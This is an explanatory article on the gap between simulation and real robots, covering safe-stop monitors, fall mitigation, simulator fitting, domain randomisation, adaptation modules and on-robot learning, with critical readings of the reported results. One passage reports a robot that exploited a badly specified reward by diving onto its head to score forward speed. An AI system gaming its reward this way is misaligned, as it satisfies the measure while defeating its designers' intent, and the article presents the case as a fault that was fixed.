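This arrangement works well where a trustworthy controller already exists, as it does for arms and slow wheeled robots, but it is much less useful for a humanoid halfway through a flip. Policies trained in the same simulator can also share its errors and output similar wrong commands, which keeps p small. Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. If one controller would pass a pillar on the left and the other on the right, the blended command may drive the robot straight at it.

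### Can the robot still stop safely?

To stop a humanoid in an emergency, a fallback controller has to take over, keep the robot balanced and bring it to a stable standing pose. People can then attach a harness and turn off the power. The stopping movement can itself go wrong if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or working close to a person.

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, turned this into a quantity that a monitor can estimate continuously:

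V(x) = the probability that the fallback controller, started in state x, reaches the standing pose within a time limit, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit

A state counts as safely stoppable if V(x) is above a chosen threshold. Whether a state qualifies depends on the fallback controller, so improving that controller makes more states safely stoppable without changing the task policy.

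The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Siemens, recorded a G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator, triggered the fallback there and noted whether the stop succeeded. They then trained a neural network to predict the result, taking extra samples from the regions where its predictions were worst. Walking was mostly safe to interrupt. Stopping was risky while the robot was picking up or placing the object, and in a typical bad stop the upper body collided with something while the legs stood still.

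On five new recordings from the physical robot, the monitor correctly identified 94.1% of the unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of the safe ones. The correct answers it was scored against seem to have come from simulated stops, as they did in training, so the test measures how well the monitor agrees with the simulator more than how well it predicts real stops.

The monitor also has a reality gap. In a simulated test with higher ground friction, its accuracy on unsafe states fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. A robot that stops abruptly on a high-friction floor can't slide a little, so it may tip over the edges of its feet. Changes to joint damping and motor gains made almost no difference.

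Sun and colleagues write that the monitor can satisfy the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of safety functions, because a cautious threshold raises its accuracy on unsafe states above 99%. This is their own assessment, not a certification. The accuracy figure comes from simulation, and at the same threshold the monitor also rejected 38% of safe states. For now, the monitor alerts a human operator. The Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute says that a robot may one day use the monitor to keep itself out of danger.

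### Falling with less damage

In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a system for the G1 that predicts falls that can't be prevented, then switches to a policy trained to land with less damage. They identified six factors that make a walking robot fall from experiments on hardware and reproduced each one in simulation.

| Factor | How the team reproduced it |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Noise 2 to 10 times as large as in training |
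| External force | A sudden change in the torso's velocity, up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
| Foot slip | A 1 m/s sideways or lengthwise jolt to the supporting foot |
| Foot trip | Unfamiliar terrain and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| System delay | A delay of up to 200 milliseconds between sensing and acting |
| Dynamic mismatch | Joint stiffness and damping between 0.2 and 3 times normal, and the centre of mass shifted by 10 cm |

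Sensor noise, delay and dynamic mismatch are parts of the reality gap, but pushes, slips and trips can topple a robot even if its simulator was perfect. Meng and colleagues found that real falls usually combine several factors, such as a slip during a delay, so each of their 81,920 simulated runs included one to three factors.

The fall predictor is a small network with memory that reads the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. For training, the team labelled the first two-thirds of the time before impact as safe and the final fraction of a second as falling. They left out the period in between, when it is unclear whether the robot could still recover. With the last 0.2 seconds labelled as falling, the predictor gave an average warning of 0.41 seconds and misclassified 0.06% of stable states. Labelling the last 0.4 seconds as falling increased the average warning to 0.70 seconds and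 that error rate to 0.16%.

Those error rates apply to single states, and the predictor checks 50 states a second. If the errors were spread evenly, a rate of 0.06% would throw the robot to the ground almost twice a minute. The errors probably cluster when the robot is unsteady, and the predictor raised no false alarms when the team pushed the physical robot. A count of false alarms per hour of ordinary work would be more informative.

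Once the predictor detects a fall, the landing policy takes over. Its training penalised impacts on the head and hands a thousand times more heavily than impacts on the shins and shoulders. Meng and colleagues compared it with other responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. Leaving the walking policy running was the worst response. The peak contact force averaged 4,036 newtons, and the robot hit a protected part, such as the head or hands, in 99% of falls. In damping mode, where the joints only resist motion, the average peak force was 3,138 newtons and the robot hit a protected part in 56% of falls. The landing policy reduced these figures to 1,279 newtons and 0.7%.

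The often-quoted reductions of 68% in contact force and 78% in joint torque come from this simulated comparison with the walking policy. On the physical robot, the team measured a peak impulse (force added up over time) over a tenth of a second that was 22% lower than in damping mode. This gain is useful, but it isn't evidence that the larger reductions carry over to hardware. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although Meng and colleagues note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage. The predictor, but not the landing policy, needed retraining for a walking controller with a different gait.

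A choice between walking on and falling is too crude for acrobatics, because a robot that can no longer complete a flip may still be able to land on its feet. Ju and colleagues therefore trained an abort policy to land the robot early, alongside a protective-fall policy. At every control step, two predictors estimate whether the flip policy and the abort policy can each avoid a fall over a short horizon. The robot continues the flip if it can, aborts if it can't, and uses the protective fall as a last resort. In simulation at four times the standard variation, the abort policy ended upright in 62% of attempts and the fall policy kept the head clear in 96%. The team also ran the full system on a physical LimX Oli humanoid performing side flips.

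Like the original policy, these predictors and backup policies depend on their training distributions. Ju and colleagues found that the choice of states used to train a predictor affected its decisions more than its architecture, sensors and length of memory combined. The behaviour of a backup policy also depends on what its designers chose to protect. *SafeFall* penalises damage to the robot's own parts but not harm to bystanders. On hardware, the robot learned to turn and put out an arm to shield its head, and the arm could strike a person standing beside it.

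## What can be built into a controller before it is frozen?

Once a policy is frozen, any protection against the reality gap must already be in its weights or in the hardware around it. Engineers can fit the simulator more closely to the robot, or vary the simulator so that the policy learns to cope with many versions of it. They can give the policy a memory from which it can infer the conditions it is working in. They can also make the robot more tolerant of control errors. Most working systems combine several of these methods.

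### Fitting the simulator to the robot

Classic system identification runs the same commands on the robot and in the simulator, compares the two movements moment by moment, and adjusts masses, friction and other simulator settings until the movements match. This works well for an arm bolted to a table. With a walking robot, a tiny difference at the start soon leads to a different step, so after a few seconds the two recordings can differ completely even if the simulator is nearly right. The comparison also needs the position and speed of the robot's body, which usually have to be measured with a motion-capture system.

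Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, get around both problems by ignoring the order of events. They pool all the joint angles, joint speeds and policy commands from many short runs, then compare the real pool with the simulated one. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the same sand-pile measure that Sohm and colleagues used on the Klask robot. For a simulator with settings θ (theta),

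cost(θ) = W_angle + W_speed + W_command

where each W is the distance for one quantity, put on a common scale and averaged over the joints. Extra friction in a knee, for example, makes high knee speeds rarer, which changes the pool of speeds even though the timing is gone. A search algorithm tries many values of θ, runs the policy in simulation with each, and moves towards those with the lowest cost. The policy then trains further in the corrected simulator.

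The settings can describe different kinds of correction. The simplest in the study is a set of six constants, one for friction and one for motor inertia at each type of joint (hip, thigh and calf). The most flexible is a small neural network for each joint, which adds a torque to the PD controller's output based on the joint's last three angles and speeds.

Dao and Fern first tried these corrections on a second simulator that stood in for the robot. When the two simulators differed only in friction and inertia, the six constants fixed the problem and the networks brought no improvement. When the second simulator had a spring in one leg, the networks closed nearly the whole gap. No set of constants could reproduce the spring's effect, and policies retrained with the fitted constants did far worse than the original policy. With a real robot, engineers don't know in advance which kind of error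 their simulator has, and fitting the wrong kind of correction can be worse than leaving the simulator alone.

With the strongest noise and badly aligned timestamps, the order-free comparison's estimates of the six constants were off by 19% on average. A moment-by-moment comparison of the same joint data was off by 86%, or by 38% when it also had the body's exact position and speed.

On hardware, the method needed a little over four minutes of data from a Unitree Go2 quadruped, collected in 64 four-second runs. Dao and Fern tied a spring to one rear leg and commanded the robot to walk forward at 1 metre per second for four seconds. The original policy missed the target distance by 2 metres and failed outright when commanded to walk to one side. After the correction and retraining, the robot missed the forward target by 0.18 metres and could also walk to that side.

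A second test used an unmodified Go2 walking on its hind legs. Forward drift during one sideways walk fell from 120 to 20 centimetres, but drift while turning in one direction grew from about 3 to 29 centimetres. Dao and Fern measured these distances by hand, to within about 5 centimetres, and give a single figure for each command, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The method failed on Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics. Whenever the original policy received a command to walk backwards, the robot became unstable and fell. The recordings therefore contained no backward walking, and the search found no correction that made the simulated robot fall in the same way. Policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed just as the original had.

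Adding the falls to the data doesn't solve this. Falls are chaotic, so two that begin alike can produce very different readings. The search can also match a recording of falls by making the simulated robot fall for the wrong reason, such as a uselessly weak knee. The policy would then learn to compensate for a fault that the real robot doesn't have.

Fitting a simulator this way therefore requires a policy that already works reasonably well on the robot. The correction is also most reliable near the recorded behaviour, and retraining changes that behaviour, so Dao and Fern suggest repeating the cycle. In the spring test, however, the correction still worked at sideways speeds the robot couldn't reach during data collection.

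### Training across many simulated worlds

Domain randomisation doesn't try to find the correct settings. Each simulated attempt draws a new set of properties ξ (xi), such as mass, friction and delay, from ranges that the engineers have chosen. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from the chosen ranges

where J_ξ(π) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with properties ξ, and E is the average over draws. Shi calls this essentially robust control, the branch of engineering that designs one controller for a whole range of possible systems. Much of robust control guards against the worst system in the range, though, whereas this formula rewards a good average.

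An invented example shows what the average does. Suppose a robot can learn two gaits. The fast one earns 10 points on floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, but on anything more slippery the robot falls and earns nothing. The careful one earns 7 points on every floor. If training draws the friction evenly from a range, the average scores are:

| Friction range in training | Fast gait | Careful gait |
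|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.4 to 1.0 | 8.3 | 7 |
| 0.2 to 1.0 | 6.3 | 7 |

Training on the narrow range selects the fast gait, and the robot falls on the first slippery floor it meets. Training on the widest range selects the careful gait, which scores 3 points less than the fast gait on every dry floor. Training on the middle range still selects the fast gait, because it has the higher average score even though it fails on a sixth of the training floors. The real robot can therefore fall on a floor inside its training range.

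*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* compared three sets of randomization ranges for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre humanoid weighing about 100 kilograms. The narrow set varied the masses of the robot's parts by up to 20% and the delay by up to 5 milliseconds. The middle set went to 40% and 10 milliseconds, and the wide set to 60% and 15 milliseconds. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow set, 0.20 with the middle set and 0.27 with the wide set. The comparison seems to have been run in a second simulator under normal conditions. Changing simulators still introduces some mismatch, which would explain why the narrow set did worst.

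### Random torques on TOCABI

The same study argues that domain randomisation has a limit that wider ranges can't remove. Consider one joint with rotational inertia I, acceleration a and motor torque τ (tau), so that I × a = τ. If the real inertia is larger by an amount m, then (I + m) × a = τ, which rearranges to

I × a = τ − m × a

The extra inertia acts like an extra torque that opposes acceleration. The study shows that every other change to the simulator's physics can also be written as an extra torque, whose form depends on the simulator's equations. Varying the mass m changes the size of the inertial torque but not its form, so no range of masses will produce the torque of a spring or a soft floor. And some properties, such as contact softness, often can't be changed in the simulator during training.

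The TOCABI team therefore generated the extra torques with a small, untrained neural network, which they gave new random weights at the start of each attempt. During the attempt, the network received the robot's state and added up to 50 newton metres of torque to each joint and up to 80 newtons of force to the body. Because the weights changed each time, the policy faced thousands of different versions of the simulated dynamics. Half of the 4,096 simulated robots ran without these disturbances, because the policy needed undisturbed attempts to learn a proper gait.

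In simulation, the team compared this method with ordinary domain randomisation and with a method that adds random forces unrelated to the robot's state. In the test with a spring in every joint, the commanded speed was 0.8 metres per second. The policies trained with random networks averaged 0.36 metres per second, those trained with random forces averaged 0.06, and the domain-randomised ones averaged zero. Even without the springs, the domain-randomised policies averaged only 0.42 metres per second, compared with 0.83 for those trained with random networks, so they were a weak baseline at that speed.

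A larger test varied the same properties that domain randomisation had varied in training. The domain-randomised policy stayed up in 94.1% of 2,048 attempts, and in 89.5% when the team widened the ranges of those properties by a tenth. The policy trained with random networks stayed up in 99.7% and 98.4% respectively, although its training had varied none of those properties except delay.

On the real TOCABI, policies from all three methods walked about equally well across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor. The team then fitted different feet that added 3 kilograms each, mounted extra batteries on the body, and had the robot walk over a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick. They tested policies from three training runs for each method. All the domain-randomised policies fell. Some of those trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly. All the policies trained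 with random networks crossed it.

That is good evidence for the method on one robot, but it comes from very few trials, and the feet, batteries and mat appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. The network's output depends only on the present state, so it can't fully imitate backlash, where the torque depends on which way the gear last moved. The engineers still have to choose the maximum size of the disturbance.

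### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case. If D is the set of disturbances that an opponent may use, training looks for the policy that maximises

min J(π, d), over all d in D

where J(π, d) is the policy's expected return under disturbance d. In the example of the two gaits, suppose the opponent may choose any friction between 0.4 and 1.0. It will always choose a value below 0.5 against the fast gait, which then scores zero, so training selects the careful gait. Over the same range, averaging selected the fast one.

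Nobody can check every disturbance in D, so engineers train an adversary, like the one that toppled ANYmal, to find disturbances that make the policy fail. They freeze the policy while the adversary trains, then freeze the adversary while the policy learns to resist it, and often repeat the cycle.

The limits on D matter as much as the ranges do in domain randomisation. If the adversary may push with any force, no gait can keep the robot upright and the policy has nothing to learn from, while gentle pushes alone teach it little new. The ANYmal team set realistic limits and used the adversary sparingly, which may help explain why their retrained controller became harder to topple without losing accuracy at ordinary walking.

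The procedure can also fail unnoticed, because the true minimum may be much lower than the worst case the adversary found. A poorly trained adversary therefore makes a fragile policy look safe. The two networks can also cycle, with the policy losing its resistance to old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Keeping earlier adversaries in training reduces that risk. However, no adversary can use a disturbance that its designers left out of D.

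### Adapting with a memory of the last half-second

A policy that could identify the floor could choose a gait to suit it. In the example with friction between 0.2 and 1.0, it could use the fast gait on the five-eighths of floors with enough grip and the careful gait on the rest. It would then average 8.9 points, compared with 7 for the careful gait alone.

A robot has no sensor for friction. Teacher-student training, which Marangola and colleagues used for camera images, avoids the need for one. In the version Shi describes for walking robots, the teacher receives physical properties the robot cannot sense, such as friction, and the student imitates the teacher using only what the real robot can measure, including a record of recent events.

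Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed an influential version called rapid motor adaptation, in which the student learns to estimate the hidden conditions instead of copying the teacher's commands. They trained it for the Unitree A1, a 12-kilogram quadruped, in three steps:

1. In simulation, an encoder network compresses 17 hidden properties, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers called z. A base policy receives z along with the robot's current state and last command, and outputs 12 target joint angles. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, over 1.2 billion simulated steps.
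2. A third network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second. Since the simulator has the true z, this is ordinary supervised learning: the module's weights change to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true value.
3. On the robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates its estimate of z about ten times a second, while the base policy issues commands a hundred times a second using the latest estimate.

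The module can estimate z because the same command produces different movements under different conditions. A leg carrying a heavy load lags behind its target, and a foot on oil slides when it pushes. If the module trained only on smooth walking under a policy with the true z, its training data would not include the stumbles that its own errors cause. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the base policy walk with the module's poor early estimates and trained the module on the resulting histories.

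All three networks keep their weights fixed on the robot. Only the estimate z, an input to the base policy, changes. When Kumar and colleagues sent the A1 across an oily plastic sheet with plastic wrapped around its feet, parts of z shifted as the robot began to slip and stayed shifted while it was on the oil. The robot crossed in 90% of runs.

Kumar and colleagues tested rapid motor adaptation in simulation, changing the conditions about once a second within ranges slightly wider than those used in training. It succeeded in 73.5% of attempts, compared with 62.4% for plain domain randomisation and 76.2% for a policy given the true z, which is the method's upper limit. Estimating z therefore achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain over domain randomisation.

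Estimating the 17 physical properties themselves worked less well, at 56.5%. Different properties can have the same effect; for example, a weak motor and a heavy load both make a leg lag. The module can't distinguish between these causes, but the policy may not need that distinction if the right response is the same.

Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, extended the approach to two-legged robots, which are less stable.

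### How far does adaptation by memory reach?

Dao and Fern argue that these methods are limited to the range of dynamics covered in training, because the real data changes only the policy's inputs. In their view, the adaptation module just selects the most suitable of the simulated worlds the policy was trained in.

The A1 also handled some conditions outside its training. It trained with loads of up to 6 kilograms but carried up to 12, its own weight, with a high success rate. It also crossed a memory-foam mattress in every trial, although it had never trained on soft ground. This may be because an untrained condition can produce the same lags and slips as a trained one, so the same response works. These indoor results come from only five trials per condition. Outdoors, the robot, which had no cameras, managed a set of steps in only 70% of attempts. Its failures included sudden drops on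 the stairs and cases where rocks blocked several legs at once.

All of TOCABI's policies included a network with memory, yet the domain-randomised ones still fell on the gym mat. This doesn't contradict the small quadruped's success on a mattress, because a 100-kilogram humanoid has much less margin for error, but it shows that success with one robot is weak evidence about another.

*LocoFormer* (2025) uses a much longer memory than earlier work and trains one policy across a wide range of computer-generated tasks. Its main reported limitations are that training takes far more computing than training a policy for a single robot, and that people still have to design the range of tasks by hand.

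Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, kept the memory short and had the module estimate physical quantities, chiefly the weight on the robot's trunk and how far each joint can move, and pass them to a frozen base policy. The module needs about 0.4 seconds of history to detect an added load or a locked joint. In simulation, estimating physical quantities and estimating a compressed code both worked well. The team chose physical quantities for the real robot because an engineer can check whether they are plausible. Kumar and colleagues had found such estimates inferior, possibly because more of the properties in their study had similar-looking effects. A locked joint and a heavy trunk are easier to tell apart than many of those properties.

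Li and colleagues ran ten trials for each condition on a real Go2. They restricted the joints of the front right leg in software and used battery packs as the load. For comparison, they ran the same base policy with a fixed description of a normal, undamaged robot.

| Change to the robot | Successes without adaptation | Successes with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Front leg limited to 30% of its normal range | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
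| Front leg limited to 10% of its normal range | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Extra load of 2.5 kg | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Extra load of 5 kg | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Adaptation helped in every case, but the success rates were only 30% with a fully locked leg and 50% with a 5-kilogram load, so the paper's description of "stable locomotion" in these conditions is generous. Half the trials with the load failed even though training had included extra loads of up to 7 kilograms. The policy without adaptation was at a disadvantage because it had learned to rely on a description of its body and was then given a false one. A domain-randomised policy that never had such a description would have been a stronger baseline, but the hardware tests didn't include one.

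### Smooth commands and soft grippers

A policy can also avoid the situations in which simulator errors matter most. Rapidly changing commands are a common example, because they depend on details of the motors that simulators model poorly. Engineers discourage them with a penalty in the reward, typically

penalty = w × (this command − the previous command)²

where w sets its strength. Squaring the difference makes shaking expensive. If a joint's target flips back and forth by 0.1 radians on each of ten steps, the squared changes add up to 0.1. If it moves 0.1 radians in one direction over the same ten steps, they add up to only 0.001.

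Excessive penalties also make a controller too cautious. Kumar and colleagues penalised abrupt changes in torque, fast joint movements, large commands and hard footfalls. When all the penalties were at full strength from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still, because the penalties for moving outweighed the reward. They solved this by starting with very small penalties and gradually increasing them as the gait improved.

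A related method penalises the policy's sensitivity to its sensors, meaning how much a command changes when a reading changes slightly. If a policy moves an ankle by 5 degrees for each degree of measured tilt, a constant sensor error of 1 degree shifts the ankle by 5 degrees. Reducing the sensitivity to 1 cuts that shift to 1 degree. But it also shrinks the response to a real tilt by the same factor, so too strong a penalty may make the robot slow to catch itself. All the TOCABI policies trained with a penalty of this kind, and the domain-randomised ones still fell on the mat.

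Mechanical compliance, or give, acts after the policy has issued its command. The contact force is roughly the gripper's stiffness multiplied by how far it presses past the point of contact. If a table is 6 millimetres higher than the policy expects, a gripper with a stiffness of 20 newtons per millimetre presses on it with 120 newtons. A soft gripper with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre presses with 6 newtons, and the arm can keep moving.

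Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, tested a compliant gripper on an arm that picks up objects. Hughes trained the policy in simulation with a rigid gripper, using domain randomisation among other methods, and fitted the compliant gripper only to the real robot. With the table 6 millimetres too high, the rigid gripper lifted the object in 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. The compliant gripper lifted it in 63.3% and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%.

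The values suggest 30 attempts with each gripper. If so, the drop in safety stops is unlikely to be a fluke, but the rise in successful lifts is less certain. This study, unlike the work on Baloo's soft arms, compared a compliant system directly with a rigid version of it. It also shows that the performance gap can shrink while the reality gap grows, because the policy did better after the gripper was replaced, even though the change made the real robot less like the simulated one.

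Compliance has drawbacks that a lifting task may not reveal. A compliant gripper gives way under intended forces as well as unexpected ones, which makes it harder to place a part precisely or push firmly. Hughes found that compliance "generally" improved performance and safety across the tests, which also covered unfamiliar objects. Even with the soft gripper, more than a third of attempts on the raised table failed to lift the object.

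### Effects that nobody simulated

None of these methods fully covers effects that the simulator leaves out. Shi gives complex airflow around a drone and the behaviour of tyres off road as examples. Engineers can widen a range or measure a value only for properties they have thought of. Random torques and soft grippers are partial exceptions, because they can help with a disturbance that nobody has identified. However, they help only with errors that resemble an extra force, so training with random torques does not prepare a policy for glare on a camera lens.

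People often introduce the effect missing from the simulator themselves, after training. *Learning to Centralize Dual-Arm Assembly* describes a team that matched its simulator to a pair of real arms as closely as it could. The team then had to limit the arms' torque, speed and stiffness to run them safely, which widened the gap between simulation and hardware again. The protective cover that jammed Baloo's arm was a similar late addition.

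*SHOES* (2026) studies a simpler change, putting shoes on a Go2 that had learned to walk without them. The shoes alter the contact between foot and ground, which may make the original policy perform worse, according to the project. A team that plans to use shoes can simulate them before training. If someone fits them a year after training, the frozen policy has to walk in shoes it never trained with, and whether it can do so can't be judged from its simulated scores.

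## Why not keep training the controller on the robot?

If a Go2 kept learning after it left the laboratory, it could practise in its new shoes until it walked well again. On-robot learning changes a policy's weights using data from the physical machine. It has worked on quadrupeds, arms and humanoids, sometimes within 20 minutes. But the robots in those experiments usually had one task to learn and people close by, while a robot at work may have many tasks and nobody to pick it up.

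### How much data does a robot need?

The rapid motor adaptation policy for the Unitree A1 quadruped trained for 1.2 billion steps in simulation. At 100 commands a second, one real robot would need

1,200,000,000 ÷ 100 = 12,000,000 seconds ≈ 139 days

of uninterrupted walking. On an eight-hour shift, with a fifth of the time lost to falls and battery changes, that becomes about 520 working days. If 4,096 simulated copies ran at ordinary speed, they would gather the same experience in 49 minutes. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022), in *A Walk in the Park*, put the experience at about four and a half months and the actual simulated run at one day.

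The same paper shows how much the figure depends on the method. Smith and colleagues trained a real A1 to walk from scratch in 20,000 steps, which is 60,000 times fewer. At 20 steps a second, that is about 17 minutes of data. They needed fewer steps partly because their learning algorithm stores every step and reuses it many times, whereas the algorithms most common in simulation soon discard old data. After each command, their algorithm makes 20 updates to a *critic*, a second network that estimates the return a command will lead to. It then uses those estimates to improve the policy.

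The 17-minute policy also had a much smaller task. It learned to walk forward on one surface, while the 1.2-billion-step policy had to cope with many loads, floors and motor strengths. Training would therefore take 139 days if a simulator's method were used unchanged on a robot, but a robot with a narrower goal can learn far faster.

### What can go wrong while a robot learns?

A learning robot has to try commands that its current policy wouldn't choose, usually by adding random noise. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution and the policy commands 12 joints 50 times a second, or 600 joint commands a second. Each has a 0.27% chance of being more than three standard deviations off, so a deviation that large occurs about 1.6 times a second. Most of these deviations have little effect, because the next command arrives before the joint has moved far. One that comes while the robot is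 balancing on one foot may tip it over.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*, consider humanoids especially vulnerable to exploration noise because their feet cover a small area. They therefore ran the policy on their robot, a Booster T1, without added noise and did the random exploration in a learned model of the robot. This model combined the known equations of motion with a network that predicted contact forces and other unknown effects.

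Training on the robot is still dangerous without the noise, because each update produces a policy that nobody has tried. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) warn in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* that a car or drone that learns as it goes might suddenly change its behaviour and crash into someone.

After a fall or a dropped part, the scene has to be reset. The T1 robot collected at most 8 seconds of data per round, so collecting 590 seconds took at least 74 rounds. When a round went wrong, an operator or an automatic check stopped the policy, and the joints switched to damping mode. The robot then used its ordinary walking controller to return to its starting place. Including the computing between rounds, collecting a few minutes of data took several hours and many battery changes.

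The reward is also harder to compute on a robot. A simulator has the exact speed and height of the body, but a robot may have no sensor for either. Huang and colleagues needed a motion-capture system to measure the T1's height. Smith and colleagues at first rewarded forward speed as measured along the A1's own body. The robot learned to dive onto its head, because when the body pitches nose-down, falling counts as forward speed. Measuring speed along the ground instead fixed this.

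Practice also wears out the robot. At two steps a second, each foot would hit the ground 24 million times in 139 days of walking. Rapidly changing commands also strain the motors, so in *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) filtered them out before they reached the motors of their A1. Such protection can slow learning. Smith and colleagues found in simulation that smoothing the joint targets made training less efficient, probably because the effect of a command then also depended on earlier commands.

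Learning also takes much more computing than running a finished policy. Smith and colleagues needed 400 critic updates a second, 20 for each of the 20 commands sent every second. Their first program ran 700 updates a second on a workstation but was too slow on the laptop they used outdoors, so they had to rewrite it. A remote computer can do this work, but then the robot can't learn when it loses its connection.

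Bad data does more lasting harm to a learning policy than to a frozen one. If a tilt sensor develops a constant error, a robot with a frozen policy will lean until someone replaces the sensor. A learning policy may adjust its weights to compensate for the error, which would make the robot lean the other way after the sensor is replaced. People could also mislead a robot on purpose. If a delivery robot earns reward whenever someone presses a "well done" button, a prankster could train it to block doorways by pressing the button each time it blocks one.

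### How further training can destroy a working policy

A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so a month of training on flat floors can change weights that it needs for stairs. A policy can also lose the skill it is practising, and much faster. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 100 training runs on an arm, a quadruped and a small race car, each of which started with a policy trained in simulation. With common default settings for further training, performance became unstable and the policies failed to improve.

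They trace the problem to the critic. It learned its estimates in the simulator, so on the robot it overrates some commands. The algorithm then changes the policy to favour those commands, which takes the robot into situations where the critic has even less data and makes worse errors. As and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". Near a stable solution, they show that the critic's error distorts each policy update by at most

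β × C × qᴹ × e

Here e is the critic's error at the start of the round of updates, and q, which is below 1, is the fraction of that error left after one critic update. M is the number of critic updates before the policy changes, β is the size of the policy's learning steps, and C measures how strongly the critic affects the policy.

If each critic update leaves 90% of the error (q = 0.9), 20 updates leave 12%. For this reason, As and colleagues updated the policy only once for every 20 critic updates, and in smaller steps. Without these two changes, training failed on all three robots.

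Old data also helps. The team first trained on equal parts stored data and new data from the robot, then gradually shifted to new data alone. Where no old data was available, they ran the unchanged policy for 5 to 20 attempts before the first update. The quadruped and the car needed this initial data to learn stably, but the arm did not.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, avoided most of the problem by freezing a humanoid's walking policy and adjusting only a short list of numbers that describe the robot's body and surroundings to the network. When they trained the whole policy further on the robot, it improved at first and then collapsed. The numbers resemble the estimate z in rapid motor adaptation, but they come from trial and error over many minutes instead of the last half-second of readings, and the robot keeps them for its next run. With this method, the robot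 can only choose among behaviours the network already contains.

### On-robot learning that worked

Several robots have learned useful behaviour on hardware despite these difficulties. Besides the projects above, in *From Knowing to Doing*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a real quadruped whose controller had a simple stepping motion built in and learned corrections to it.

| Study | Robot and task | Starting point | Time on the robot | Result |
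|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | A1 quadruped walks forward | Untrained | 20 minutes per surface | Walked on all five surfaces |
| Wu and colleagues | A1 rolls over, stands up and walks | Untrained | 1 hour | Did all three consistently |
| Wu and colleagues | UR5 arm moves balls between bins | Untrained | 8 hours | 2.5 balls a minute |
| Ye and colleagues | Quadruped walks forward or turns | Built-in stepping motion | 20 minutes | Learned either skill |
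| Hu and colleagues | Small humanoid walks on a treadmill | Trained in simulation | 20 minutes | Doubled its walking speed |
| Huang and colleagues | Booster T1 humanoid walks | Trained in simulation | 80 to 590 seconds of data | More upright, smoother walk |
| As and colleagues | Franka arm lifts a cube | Trained in simulation | About 10 minutes | Almost perfect success rate |

The 2022 results showed that a robot could learn to walk from scratch without a simulator. Smith and colleagues' A1 learned to walk in all four runs on foam mats and in one run each on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Wu and colleagues' A1 started on its back and learned to walk. They then kept knocking it over with a pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

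Each project narrowed the range of movements the robot could try. Smith and colleagues kept every joint target within 0.2 or 0.4 radians of a default posture, and in simulation the robot made no progress without that limit. Ye and colleagues multiplied the learned correction by a small factor before adding it to the stepping motion, so the robot stayed close to a sensible gait.

The humanoids needed a good starting policy. In Huang and colleagues' tests, none of the learning methods mastered the walking task within 48 hours without large-scale training in simulation first.

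Outside help was just as important. People moved the A1s when they reached the edge of the training area, and stood by to reset the Franka arm. In HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues' system for precise manipulation, people correct the robot's movements while it learns. Hu and colleagues replaced most of the human work with a robot arm that held the humanoid by elastic ropes. The arm followed the humanoid's movements, gradually reduced its support, and lifted the humanoid after a fall. The humanoid walked on a treadmill that adjusted to its pace, and the treadmill's speed served as the reward.

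The humanoid in that study was 56 centimetres tall and weighed 3.4 kilograms, so a fall would do little damage. After further training, it pulled down on the supporting arm with an average force of 1 newton, compared with 3.7 newtons before. The robot had therefore learned to carry more of its own weight, although each average comes from only three training runs.

Some of the gains may be larger than they would be in ordinary use, because some teams deliberately started from weak policies. Huang and colleagues removed most of the energy penalties from the T1's simulated training, and the policy then failed on the robot. As and colleagues trained their quadruped on a narrow range of speeds to leave it something to learn. The Franka arm is a better test of transfer, because its failures came mainly from errors in the simulated contact and images. It could find and approach the cube but often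 failed to lift it, and ten minutes of practice fixed the lifting problem.

None of these studies tests a robot over months of work with changing tasks. Smith and colleagues' robot learned each surface from scratch, so the experiment can't show whether a robot that has learned to walk on mulch still walks well on a lawn. The studies also measure progress mainly by reward, speed or posture, which are poor indicators of how often the robot fell while learning.

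### Should a working robot ever stop learning?

*Position*, a 2026 paper, treats the gap between simulator and robot as a reason to keep learning. Its argument applies to deployed reinforcement learning in general, under conditions it calls "measurable deployment". The system can't reach the best possible behaviour with its limited capacity, time and data, but it still receives a trustworthy reward after it starts work. The paper argues that the best systems under these conditions never stop learning, because they can always use the reward to improve.

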